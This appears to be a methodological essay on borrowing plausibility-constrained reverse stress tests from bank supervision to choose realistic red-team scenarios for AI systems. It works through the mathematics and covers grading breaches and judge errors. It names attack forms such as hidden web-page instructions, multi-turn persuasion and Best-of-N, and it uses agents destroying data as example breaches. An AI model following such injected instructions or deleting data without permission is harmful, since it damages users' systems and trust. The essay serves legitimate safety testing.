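# Choosing adversarial yet realistic red-team scenarios for AI systems with plausibility-constrained reverse stress tests

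## Reverse stress tests, red teaming and the problem of realism

In a stress test, a bank works out how it would fare under bad conditions. In a reverse stress test, the bank first specifies a failure and then looks for conditions that would cause it. Red teaming, which AI developers adopted from the military and computer security, is the search for inputs or situations in which an AI system behaves badly. In each case, somebody has to choose the scenarios, and that choice limits what the test can reveal.

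Finance has a partly mathematical method for choosing stress scenarios. The tester starts from a failure and searches for conditions that could cause it, considering only those with a non-negligible probability under a distribution stated in advance. It is an open question whether the same constraint can guide the choice of red-team scenarios for AI. Researchers have tried several parts of the method on AI systems, mostly under other names, but the method as a whole remains a proposal.

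### From scenario to loss and back

Suppose a euro-area bank has lent Swiss francs to customers who earn euros, as in the example in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009). In a forward stress test, the risk manager chooses a scenario in which the franc gains 20 percent against the euro while the economy shrinks by 2 percent. The manager then calculates how many customers could no longer pay, how much the bank would lose and how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) would remain. If capital stays above the required minimum, the bank passes, but the result applies only to that scenario.

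In a reverse test, the manager starts with capital below the minimum and asks which movements of the exchange rate, interest rates and the economy would take it there. There are usually many. A franc that triples in value overnight would do it, but the bank can do little with that scenario. A 12 percent rise in the franc might also do it if it coincided with higher interest rates and a mild recession, none of which would be remarkable alone. The bank can act on this combination, for instance by buying a hedge that pays out when the franc rises.

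The *scenario* is the set of conditions the manager tests the bank against. A *breach* is an outcome past a stated limit, in this case capital below the minimum. To say that the mild recession is more plausible than the tripled franc, the manager needs a *reference distribution*, a probability distribution over scenarios, here based on years of exchange rates, interest rates and growth figures. The *plausibility floor* is the lowest plausibility a scenario may have and still enter the search, and any sensible floor would exclude the tripled franc.

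The search can run in two ways. Breuer and colleagues fix a plausibility floor and look for the worst loss among the scenarios above it. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes the dominant approach to reverse stress testing as fixing an extreme loss and looking for the most likely conditions that produce it. Both methods need a reference distribution, and both give poor results if that distribution is poor.

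### Where the supervisors' version came from

Supervisors had the idea of reverse stress testing before the 2008 financial crisis. *Stress testing* (Brough, 2008), slides from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, lists the kinds of test that the FSA had distinguished in a 2005 discussion paper. The list includes historical shocks, severe but unlikely events, and a reverse test to explore a firm's "point of failure".

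After the run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, the FSA concluded that UK firms were still testing themselves against shocks that were too mild and too short, and it proposed reverse stress tests as a remedy, according to Risk.net's *FSA plans reverse stress tests*. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, described the same weakness on a wider scale in its post-mortem, *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009). Before the financial crisis, the scenarios that banks called severe typically implied losses of no more than one quarter's earnings, and boards and senior managers often regarded anything more extreme as implausible. Most senior managers also saw little value in working back from a very unlikely failure, but the Committee recommended that banks do so.

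The UK made reverse stress testing compulsory. Banks, building societies and insurers within the rule's scope had to have procedures in place by 14 December 2010, and investment firms within its scope by 28 March 2011, according to the FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011). The rule, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has kept online as *Reverse stress testing*, requires a firm to identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable, assess how likely they are, and take measures if the risk of failure exceeds what it is willing to bear. A plan fails when the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can no longer do business, which may happen well before it runs out of money. The PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) repeats the duty almost word for word.

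The UK regime applies plausibility only loosely. The FSA asked firms to start with many plausible scenarios and narrow them to those most likely to cause failure. Firms could do this by ranking the scenarios, without computing any probabilities.

The European Central Bank came closer to using a reference distribution in its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk (ECB, 2026). It gave all 110 participating banks the same breach, a fall of at least 3 percentage points in their core capital ratio (their best loss-absorbing capital as a share of risk-weighted assets), and required each to devise a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains the size of the fall by reference to the last 15 to 20 years, when EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year lost a median of about 2.25 to 2.5 points. About a quarter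 of the banks chose a Middle East conflict, including closure of the Strait of Hormuz, as a trigger.

The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to it, which was not necessarily the most likely one. It then judged severity by comparing each bank's assumed shocks to output, unemployment, property prices and inflation with the historical distribution of those figures. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB notes that if a shock is larger than is statistically plausible, either the bank carries little risk or its models respond too weakly to adverse shocks. Similarly, if a red team can break an AI system only with an outlandish scenario, the system may be sound or the team's search may be weak.

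### Red teaming, and two ways to choose badly

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In the Kriegsspiel that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). American analysts used the same colours in Cold War simulations, and from the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems. AI developers adopted red teaming much later. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The paper cites the definition of red teaming in a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

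A tester might argue with a chatbot over many turns until it gives advice it should withhold, or hide an instruction in a web page that an AI agent will read. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. A scenario for an agent therefore includes the user's request, the earlier conversation, the available tools and permissions, and the state of the environment, such as which files exist and whether they are backed up. A breach might be the agent deleting data without permission. The number of possible scenarios is practically unlimited, and a team that picks them by hand can test only the ones its members think of.

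Breuer and colleagues identified two errors that banks can make when they hand-pick stress scenarios. They may neglect plausible scenarios, often because nothing like them has happened yet, which can create an illusion of safety. They may also consider implausible scenarios, and then management has to decide whether to react to an alarming result from a situation it has little reason to expect.

AI testing has well-documented gaps. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is done only in English and that most AI experts fail to consider insiders, people who turn a system against the organisation that gave them access to it. A team that tests a customer-service assistant only in English could miss that the assistant gives out account details to anyone who asks in Polish, even if Polish speakers write to it every day. Some organisers try to widen the search by inviting the public. *Reality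 Check* (2025) describes exercises in which people with no training in attacks look for failures and "off-label" uses that expert red teamers may not anticipate.

The opposite error, testing an unrealistic scenario, is easy to make with a language model because any text is a possible input. If a tester writes a forty-message history in which a fictional government authorises an agent to wipe a server, and the agent complies, the company learns that its agent can fail but still doesn't know whether to delay the launch. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a team that works through the most sophisticated published attacks may be preparing for attacks it will seldom face.

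Some tests should ignore plausibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for highly capable AI, includes "alignment stress tests", in which a red team takes an argument that a system is safe and looks for any deployment situation in which a property the argument relies on fails. This is a reasonable way to attack a claim about all situations, because a single counterexample refutes it, however implausible. But a company deciding what to repair before next month's release needs to know how likely each failure is.

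The way banks have used the word "implausible" is a warning, though. A manager who can dismiss a scenario as far-fetched without citing a standard will be tempted to dismiss the expensive ones. This is probably the best reason to write down the reference distribution and the plausibility floor before the search begins. People can still argue about them, but others can inspect what was written, and the argument happens before anyone knows which scenarios will be embarrassing.

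### A record of conditions, not of failures

Estimating the reference distribution does not require a long record of serious failures, which AI systems lack, because the distribution describes the conditions a system meets rather than its failures. Breuer and colleagues, for example, estimate the distribution of risk factors such as exchange rates and economic growth from historical data. They then use a model of the loan book to calculate what each combination would cost, so the data need not include any bank failures.

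On paper the same split works for AI. The chance that a task ends in a breach is a sum over scenarios:

P(breach) = Σ P(scenario) × P(breach | scenario)

P(scenario) is the reference distribution. For an assistant already in use, logs of ordinary requests could supply at least part of it, even if the assistant has never caused a breach, such as deleting a file it should have kept. P(breach | scenario) is the failure rate, the share of repeated runs of one scenario that end in a breach. A developer can estimate this rate by running the AI system itself through the scenario a thousand times in an isolated environment, whereas a bank has to calculate its losses from a model because it cannot go bankrupt as a test. In this one respect the AI case looks easier than the banking case, provided that the system behaves under test as it does in use.

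A record of past conditions can still mislead. According to the Basel Committee, a long period of stability before the crisis had filled banks' data with benign conditions, and historical correlations proved unreliable once the crisis began. The Committee concluded that estimating the probability of stress events in advance is problematic and that expert judgement deserves weight alongside the statistics. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) adds that a model can match the observed correlations and still produce extreme scenarios that misrepresent how a crisis works. Both warnings probably apply more strongly to AI, where records are short and a new tool or permission can suddenly change the conditions. A system that has not been deployed has no record of its own. Still, the Basel Committee listed new products that had never experienced severe strain among the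 areas that benefit most from reverse stress tests, because ordinary risk models have so little data on them.

### How far the idea has travelled

Several lines of work already borrow from bank regulation or start from failures. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) maps six mechanisms of Basel III, the post-crisis rules for banks, onto AI governance. It aims to detect and contain risks that build up across the whole industry, and hardly addresses how to choose test scenarios. In autonomous driving, *SPHINX* (2026) starts from a diagnosed failure of a driving system and generates further scenarios that reproduce it, repairing or rejecting those that break the simulator's constraints. It therefore works backward from failure, as a reverse stress test does, but it only requires scenarios to be feasible. Feasibility is a weaker limit than plausibility, because a scenario can run in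 a simulator even if no driver will ever meet it. Adaptive stress testing, which grew out of aviation safety, comes closer to a plausibility limit by searching for likely failures under a probability model.

In August 2026, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written from within the US Federal Reserve system, explicitly extended reverse stress testing from bank supervision to AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the method matters most when an analyst cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they say is normal with AI agents. They also adapt the standard formula for a bank's expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share lost and the amount at stake. Their version multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm reaches.

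In designing scenarios, however, Nagaraj and Lee depart from the finance method by penalising a scenario for the resources an attacker would need rather than for its implausibility. They reason that people who attack an AI agent study its defences and adapt, unlike the interest rates in a bank's stress test, so past attacks don't limit what future ones can look like. This argument is strong for scenarios that include an attacker. It is much weaker for accidents, such as when a hurried employee gives a vague instruction to an agent that has more permissions than the task needs. For accidents, a reference distribution over ordinary conditions remains the natural tool. Nagaraj and Lee offer theory with illustrative numbers, and they describe fitting it to data from deployed systems as "the central open problem we delineate but do not solve".

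## How finance turns plausibility into a constraint

A bank that has estimated how exchange rates, interest rates and growth move together still needs a rule for choosing scenarios from that estimate. It can search for the worst case above a plausibility floor, or for the most likely breach. It can also choose a whole distribution of scenarios that leans toward bad outcomes but stays close to the reference distribution. All three rules treat a scenario as a list of numbers, while most of an AI scenario isn't numerical. But banks have run into several problems that a red team would also meet, and these are easier to see with numbers.

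### Distance as a measure of plausibility

When risk factors vary continuously, every exact combination of values has probability zero, so probability alone cannot rank scenarios. Breuer and colleagues instead measure how far a scenario lies from the average one, in standard deviations, and adjust for correlation. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance:

distance(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

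Here x is the list of the scenario's factor values, and μ is the list of each factor's average. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how strongly each pair moves together. With a single factor, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average.

Take two factors with average 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The squared distance is (4/3)(x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂²), so the scenario (1.5, 1.5) is at distance 1.73 and (1.5, −1.5) is at distance 3. Both scenarios move each factor by 1.5, but the second moves them in opposite directions, which is unusual for factors that tend to rise and fall together. Requiring a minimum plausibility means setting a maximum distance, and for two factors the scenarios that meet this limit fill an ellipse.

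Breuer and colleagues restrict the method to elliptical distributions, a family in which scenarios at equal distance are equally likely. The family includes the normal distribution and Student's t, which gives extreme values more weight. The choice between them affects how a distance translates into a probability. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues, 2019) considers a fund manager who worries that two strategies will lose 10 and 20 percent in a year. With the same volatilities and correlation, about 12 percent of scenarios are at least that extreme under a normal distribution, and 32 percent under a Student's t with two degrees of freedom. The distance itself depends on the covariance matrix. Large joint losses lie close to the average if the manager estimates the matrix from a crisis, but far from it if the estimate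 comes from a calm period.

### Searching from the floor and from the breach

Suppose the loss in the two-factor example is x₁ + x₂ and a breach is a loss of at least 3. The loss has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 and standard deviation 1.73, so a breach begins 3 / 1.73 = 1.73 standard deviations above the average. If the factors are normally distributed, the probability of a breach is about 4.2 percent.

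The most likely breach is the scenario with the smallest distance among those that lose at least 3, which is (1.5, 1.5) at distance 1.73. The scenario (3, 0) loses just as much, but its distance is 3.46 and its probability density is about 90 times lower. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (Zhou and Nolde, 2024) defines the stress scenario as the peak of the density given that the loss has passed the threshold. This is equivalent to the search above, because conditioning on a breach divides the density of every breaching scenario by the same number and so leaves their order unchanged.

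To find the worst plausible case, the tester limits the distance and maximises the loss. When the loss is a weighted sum of the factors, with weights w, Traccucci and colleagues show that the largest loss within distance k is k√(wᵀΣw), and the scenario that produces it is kΣw/√(wᵀΣw). In the example, a limit of 2 gives the scenario (1.73, 1.73) and a loss of 3.46. A limit of 1.73 gives (1.5, 1.5) again. For a linear loss like this one, both searches find scenarios on the same line.

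The two results still mean different things. With a plausibility limit of 1, the worst case loses only 1.73, so no scenario within the limit causes a breach. A search for the most likely breach returns a scenario whenever a breach is possible, however unlikely it is. If a red team reports that scenario without its plausibility, the developer cannot tell whether the danger is routine or extremely rare.

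A search that returns only one scenario can also miss others. Traccucci and colleagues show that when losses depend nonlinearly on the risk factors, as they do with options, a given loss may have one, two or infinitely many most plausible scenarios. Zhou and Nolde found this problem in 3,078 days of real exchange rates for a bank's currency portfolios. In one portfolio of five currencies, large losses usually came when the rates for the Canadian and Australian dollars rose, but in early 2016 and the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic they came when those rates fell. Because the highest peak of the density would represent only one of these patterns, Zhou and Nolde split the data into two groups and search each separately.

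*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* addresses the same problem by collecting all breaching scenarios that are nearly as likely as the most likely one, even if they involve quite different events. This seems the better approach for red teaming, where an agent might delete the wrong files because of a vague request or a misleading folder name, and fixing one cause would leave the other in place.

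That paper also shows how easy it is to define a breach wrongly. It sets the limit at 97 percent of the bank's starting capital ratio and presents this as a counterpart to the ECB's fall of 3 percentage points. For a bank that starts at 15 percent, the paper's limit is 14.55 percent, whereas a fall of 3 points would take the ratio to 12 percent. The search would therefore return a much milder scenario than the ECB intended.

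### Stressing the whole distribution

Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, replace the single scenario with what they call a mixed scenario, which is a distribution over the risk factors. This requires a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and they use relative entropy:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/P(x)]

P is the reference distribution and Q is the stressed one. Relative entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and it is 0 if Q and P are identical. If vague deletion requests make up 1 percent of an agent's tasks under P and 10 percent under Q, and the other tasks keep their relative proportions, the relative entropy is about 0.14 nats.

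The tester sets a budget of k nats and looks for the distribution with the highest expected loss within it. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, show that under mild conditions the solution has a simple form, known as exponential tilting:

Q(x) = P(x) e^{θL(x)} / E_P[e^{θL}]

L(x) is the loss in scenario x, and the denominator, an average under P, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tester raises θ from 0 until the relative entropy reaches k. As θ rises, probability shifts from scenarios with smaller losses to those with larger ones. The resulting distribution also solves the reverse problem, because it has the smallest relative entropy of all distributions with the same expected loss.

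In the two-factor example, tilting moves the centre of the distribution to (1.5θ, 1.5θ) without changing the variances or correlation. The relative entropy between the tilted and original distributions is 1.5θ² nats. With a limit of 1.5 nats, θ is 1 and the centre is (1.5, 1.5), the most likely breach under the original distribution. The average loss then equals the breach threshold of 3, so only half of the scenarios drawn from the stressed distribution cause a breach.

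| Formulation | Fixed in advance | The search maximises | Result in the two-factor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible case | Distance of at most 2 | Loss | (1.73, 1.73), loss 3.46 |
| Most likely breach | Loss of at least 3 | Plausibility | (1.5, 1.5), distance 1.73 |
| Stressed distribution | Relative entropy of at most 1.5 nats | Expected loss | Distribution centred on (1.5, 1.5), average loss 3 |

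A tester may want every draw to end in a breach. Call the set of breaching scenarios B. Any Q that puts all its weight on B has a minimum cost, which a short calculation gives. Inside B, P(x) equals P(x | B) × P(B). Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy splits it in two:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P(· | B)) − log P(B)

Relative entropy is never negative, so the total is at least −log P(B). It equals that minimum only if Q is P(· | B), the reference distribution conditioned on a breach. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) proves the result for general probability spaces. In the example, the minimum is −log 0.0416, or 3.18 nats, while for a one-in-a-million breach it would be 13.8 nats.

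Conditioning on B discards the harmless scenarios and keeps the rest in their original proportions. In principle, a red team could do this without optimisation by running randomly drawn ordinary tasks and keeping those that end in a breach. But a one-in-a-million breach would occur only about once in a million runs, so testers need to search for it.

Maximising the expected loss is a slightly different aim from making a breach certain. Tilting that uses the full 3.18 nats gives an average loss of 4.37, but only 79 percent of draws cause a breach. Conditioning uses the same number of nats and makes every draw a breach, but the average loss is 3.70. The two aims coincide if the loss is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, as it often would be for an AI agent. Tilting then raises the share of breaching scenarios without changing their relative probabilities. In the example, 0.92 nats bring that share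 to half, and 3.18 nats bring it to 100 percent.

Breuer and Csiszár describe the method's limits. The tester has to choose the budget k by hand. If large losses are common enough (technically, if E_P[e^{θL}] is infinite for every positive θ), the worst expected loss is infinite under any budget above zero, so the constraint doesn't limit it. Capping the loss avoids this. If P gives a set of scenarios zero probability, any Q that gives the set positive probability has infinite relative entropy, so no finite budget allows those scenarios. A bank can usually avoid this last problem by choosing a smooth distribution. The problem is more serious for an AI agent, because a developer who estimates P by counting past tasks gives zero probability to any tool that nobody has used yet.

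Breuer and Csiszár also use relative entropy to express doubt about P itself. Q is then a distribution that might be the true one, given errors in the data or the model. They point out that conditioning on a rare event gives distributions too far from P to be explained by such errors. A red team should therefore say whether its budget describes uncertainty about what users do or a deliberate selection of bad cases, since a sensible budget for one may be far too large or too small for the other.

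*Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal, 2022) applies the approach to losses that arrive over time. In the reference model, losses arrive at random, and neither their rate nor the distribution of their sizes depends on earlier losses. In the model closest to it that meets the stress conditions, both depend on the time and the current state of the process. Stressing a sequence can thus make later events depend on earlier ones, even if they were independent in the reference model. This may matter for AI agents that work through long tasks.

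Supervisors have begun to use a related measure to grade existing scenarios. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a forecasting model's shocks must depart from their usual distribution to reproduce the adverse scenarios in EU-wide bank stress tests. On its scale, 0.5 means no departure and 1 means an extreme one. The 2020 scenario scores 0.81, the 2023 scenario about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario about 0.90. The paper treats a higher score as a sign of both lower plausibility and greater severity, which is reasonable for a general downturn. But the score can't replace a calculation of harm to a particular bank, because two equally implausible scenarios can do very different damage.

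### A loan book with a hidden weakness

Breuer and colleagues demonstrate this with the Swiss-franc lender. They model portfolios of 100 one-year loans of 10,000 euros each, made in either euros or francs, to borrowers rated B+ (a 2 percent chance of default) or BBB+ (0.1 percent). In ordinary conditions, the bank expects to earn about 16,000 euros on each portfolio.

Their hand-picked scenario is a recession in which GDP shrinks by 3 percent and the other factors take the values one would expect in such a recession. It lies at distance 5.42. They then search for the worst case at the same distance, with these results for expected profit in euros:

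| Portfolio | Ordinary conditions | GDP −3% | Worst case at equal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franc loans, B+ | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Franc loans, BBB+ | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euro loans, B+ | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euro loans, BBB+ | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The recession reduces the expected profit of the B+ franc portfolio by 51 euros. A manager who tested only that scenario would conclude that the portfolio was almost immune to severe stress. But the worst case produces a loss larger than the roughly 80,000 euros of capital that the rules required the bank to hold against the loans. For the euro loans, however, the hand-picked recession was a fairly good choice.

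To find the cause of a loss, Breuer and colleagues set one factor to its worst-case value, leave the others at their averages, and calculate what share of the full loss results. The exchange rate is the key factor for the franc loans. In the worst case within distance 4 for the B+ portfolio, it alone produces 65.3 percent of the loss, while interest rates alone produce 0.4 percent and GDP 0.1 percent. The remaining third appears only when the factors move together. A red team could do the same by adding one unusual element at a time to an otherwise ordinary task. If no single element makes the agent fail, the combination causes the failure, and a fix aimed at one element may have side effects on many harmless tasks.

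Changing the plausibility floor can reverse the direction of the most harmful move. For the BBB+ franc loans, the worst case within distance 4 is a weaker franc, because the bank earns its margin in francs, but it still expects a profit of 13,859 euros. Within distance 6, the worst case is a much stronger franc, which leaves borrowers owing more than they can pay, and the bank expects to lose 135,203 euros. A manager who stopped at 4 would buy protection against a weaker franc when the larger danger is a stronger one. This is a good reason to run any such search at several floors and compare the results.

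The distance of 5.42 is useful for comparing the two scenarios, since both are measured the same way, but it shouldn't be read as a literal probability. Under a normal distribution, a single factor falls 5.42 standard deviations below its average about once in 30 million draws, yet the euro-area economy shrank by more than 4 percent in 2009, the year the paper appeared.

### Extra factors and factors left alone

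An early way of defining the plausibility floor made the result depend on the number of factors in the model, which is partly arbitrary. Breuer and colleagues describe two managers who test the same bond portfolio. One represents each yield curve (interest rates for loans of different lengths) with 7 points and has 150 factors, while the other uses 15 points and has 310. Each searches the ellipsoid that contains 95 percent of the probability, and the manager with 310 factors finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large.

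This problem, dimensional dependence, arises because each extra factor adds variation, so a typical draw lies further from the average. With normally distributed factors, the ellipsoid must extend to distance 13.4 to hold 95 percent of the probability for 150 factors, and to 18.8, or 1.4 times as far, for 310. The remedy is to fix the distance, k, instead of the probability inside the ellipsoid. An irrelevant factor then has no effect on the maximum loss, k√(wᵀΣw), because its weight in the loss is zero.

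Traccucci and colleagues mention two other remedies. One sets the limit at the distance of a known historical episode, and the other fixes the loss and searches for the most plausible scenario. *Extremely (un)likely*, by Mouy, Archer and Selmi, also presents a method whose scenarios stay the same when someone adds unrelated factors.

A fixed distance limit can exclude ordinary days when there are many factors. With 150 normally distributed factors, a typical draw lies about 12.2 from the average, so an ordinary day would exceed a limit of 5.42. The limit is usable only because the search leaves irrelevant factors at their averages, which never happens on a real day. Text poses a similar problem because a longer text is almost always less probable than a shorter one.

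A tester who stresses one or two factors must also decide what to do with the rest. Breuer and colleagues list four options: leave the other factors at their last observed values, set them to their ordinary averages, set them to the averages expected given the stressed factors, or draw them at random from their distribution given the stressed factors. For elliptical distributions, the last two options are equally plausible, and no other treatment of the remaining factors is more plausible.

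Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, write out the rule for normally distributed returns. If the tester sets factor 1 to s, the most likely value of factor 2 is

x₂ = μ₂ + [cov(x₁, x₂)/var(x₁)] × (s − μ₁)

In the two-factor example, setting x₁ to 3 gives x₂ = 1.5 and a distance of 3, while leaving x₂ at 0 gives a distance of 3.46. Leaving a factor unchanged therefore makes the scenario less plausible, even though it looks cautious. Sparviero and Viola give the example of a 30 percent fall in US shares, which would be unlikely to leave bond yields, credit spreads and exchange rates unchanged.

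When Sparviero and Viola drop the assumption of normality, they take the days on which the stressed asset moved by about the chosen amount and average the other assets' returns on those days. This method is simple and needs little theory. It could fail if those days fall into two distinct groups, as with Zhou and Nolde's currencies, because the average might then not resemble any day that occurred.

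The equivalent for an agent would be to give it unusually broad permissions and then draw the user's role, the files and the earlier conversation from tasks in which agents really had such permissions. The rule for unstressed factors is meant to prevent strange combinations of individually ordinary elements, such as an intern's homework assistant that can delete a company's production database.

### Scenarios beyond the observed range

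Banks often want scenarios worse than any in their data. In *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, Anand Deo produces them by stretching existing observations. The method uses large deviations theory, which describes how quickly an event's probability shrinks as the event becomes more extreme. A central result of the theory is that when a very rare event happens, it almost always happens in the least improbable way. Deo therefore counts an extreme scenario as plausible if it lies near the least improbable combinations that produce a given loss.

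To compare factors with different tails, Deo rescales each value t to −log P(factor > t), so that a one-in-a-thousand move has the same size in every factor. This rescaling defines plausibility, but the stretching uses the raw values, which must not be negative. The tester chooses a stretch factor s above 1 and multiplies each value z by s to the power κ, where κ is log(1 + z) divided by log(1 + the largest value in that observation). The largest value is therefore multiplied by s and smaller ones grow less, so a factor that dominates an observation still dominates after stretching. With s = 2, the observation (10, 10) becomes (20, 20), while (10, 1) becomes roughly (20, 1.2).

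The tester then calculates the loss for every stretched observation and keeps those that exceed the threshold. Deo proves that, as the threshold rises, the kept observations concentrate on the most likely combinations that breach it, just as real breaches would.

Deo tested the method on simulated losses in a reinsurance network and a network of banks. The tests used samples of 250 to 1,000 observations and compared the results with a million draws from the true distribution. In the reinsurance network, the stretched scenarios stayed close to the true ones at a loss level that only one observation in a thousand exceeds. A standard alternative, which had the correct distribution for each factor but linked the factors as a normal distribution would, produced no scenario above that level in 100,000 draws.

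This is encouraging, but a sample of 1,000 contains about one such loss on average, so the tests reach only a little beyond the data. Extrapolating further depends on two assumptions. The joint tail of the factors must keep the same shape further out, with the probability of extreme values falling off in a regular way. The loss must also eventually grow in proportion to the factors, so that doubling an extreme scenario roughly doubles the loss (Deo allows other powers after a transformation). Neither assumption allows for a mechanism that appears only outside the observed range, such as an emergency market closure.

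An AI agent would often violate the assumption about losses. It may handle a request correctly nine times and delete everything the tenth time because one word has changed. Doubling a sentence also has no clear meaning. Stretching might work for the numerical parts of a scenario, such as the number of files or the length of a session, but probably not for much else.

Extrapolation also carries over any error in the reference distribution, and the damage can be hard to notice. *Reverse Stress Testing* (Albanese, Crépey and Iabichino, 2020) reports a reverse stress test of one portfolio of about 100,000 derivative trades under two interest-rate models. The expected cost of defaults by the bank's trading partners was almost the same under both, at 242 and 248 million dollars, but the cost of the capital the bank would need, which depends on extreme losses, differed by 41 percent. The worst scenarios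 had interest rates near zero under one model and as low as −3.5 percent under the other, a widely used model with no lower bound on rates. Albanese and colleagues consider rates that low unrealistic, but a bank that trusted this model would have paid for protection against them. A plausibility floor would have been little help, because the bank would have measured plausibility with the same model.

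## Defining the breach and the scenario for an AI system

A bank's accounts show whether its capital ratio has fallen below the minimum. It is harder to agree on whether "the assistant was racist" or "the agent was careless with data", so before searching for scenarios, the tester has to turn such a harm into a rule that a grader can apply in the same way to every run. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model (usually called a judge). The rule and the grader should stay fixed during the search. Otherwise, a late scenario may look worse than an early one only because the grading became stricter.

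### From a harm to a rule

Human graders need a rule about conduct they can see. In *STAR* (2024), a study of human red teaming, the grading form quoted a rule against singling out an individual for emotional abuse, bullying or non-physical attacks. Graders chose one of four answers, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't break the rule". The instructions on the form were to judge only the chatbot, which is sensible because red teamers often write abusive messages themselves.

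Agents are easier to grade because their actions leave records. *Workerville* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, counts a destructive operation only if the agent completes a high-impact action or leaves a lasting change, such as moved funds or altered production data. Each task lists the evidence that would confirm it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives agents vague instructions for running software systems and uses a program to answer three yes/no questions about each run: whether the agent took the safe action on the intended target, whether it acted on a wrong target, and whether it did more than the task required. An agent that force-deletes a protected branch of code may have done what the user asked, so a grader that checked only for completion would pass it.

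The program can check the agent's actions or the final state they produce. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the final database with a target state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends this approach because it removes subjectivity. But an agent that deletes a folder and then restores it from a backup leaves the same final state as one that never touched it. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on computer infrastructure, found that action logs and final-state checks expose different risks. A red team worried about deletion should probably use both.

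Some harms come in degrees. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for harmful actions by computer-use agents that have received harmless instructions. Its judge scores each run from 0 to 100, with a written description at every 25 points. The search collects runs that score at least 50, the level for partly harmful behaviour, and these count as breaches. It can also use a run that scores lower, such as 40, to choose where to look next.

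### What grading errors do to a search

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary replies can still mislead a search. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies and the tester tries 100 harmless scenarios, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 percent. When that happens, a search that keeps the highest-scoring scenario will select a false alarm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels of replies to attacks on four open models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. The four judges would probably do better on ordinary replies, but a search returns flagged ones. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it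 was the least successful after correction for false alarms.

The mistakes also follow patterns that a search can learn to exploit. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts and found 43 false alarms and 3 missed harms. In every false alarm, the model had refused and then added harmless related content, such as advice on prevention. An automated red team in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) received a toxicity score of 0.9871 for a polite reply about whether cats can be friends with people. A search that maximises the judge's score will produce more replies like these.

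Using several judges doesn't reliably help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. More usefully, it recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. A person can then read a sample before anyone reports a breach.

Known error rates allow a correction. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit when a judge does most of the grading. They translate the limit on real failures into a limit on flagged replies:

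limit on flagged replies = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit on real failures

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies it flags. With a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 5 percent, the judge would flag 5.85 percent of replies from a model whose failure rate is exactly at the 1 percent limit. Only about 15 percent of those flagged replies would be real failures. Feng and colleagues estimate the two rates from a small set of human labels and make the test stricter to allow for errors in those estimates. A red team should use labelled replies from its own search, since the judge's error rates may be different on everyday conversations.

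### One scenario, many outcomes

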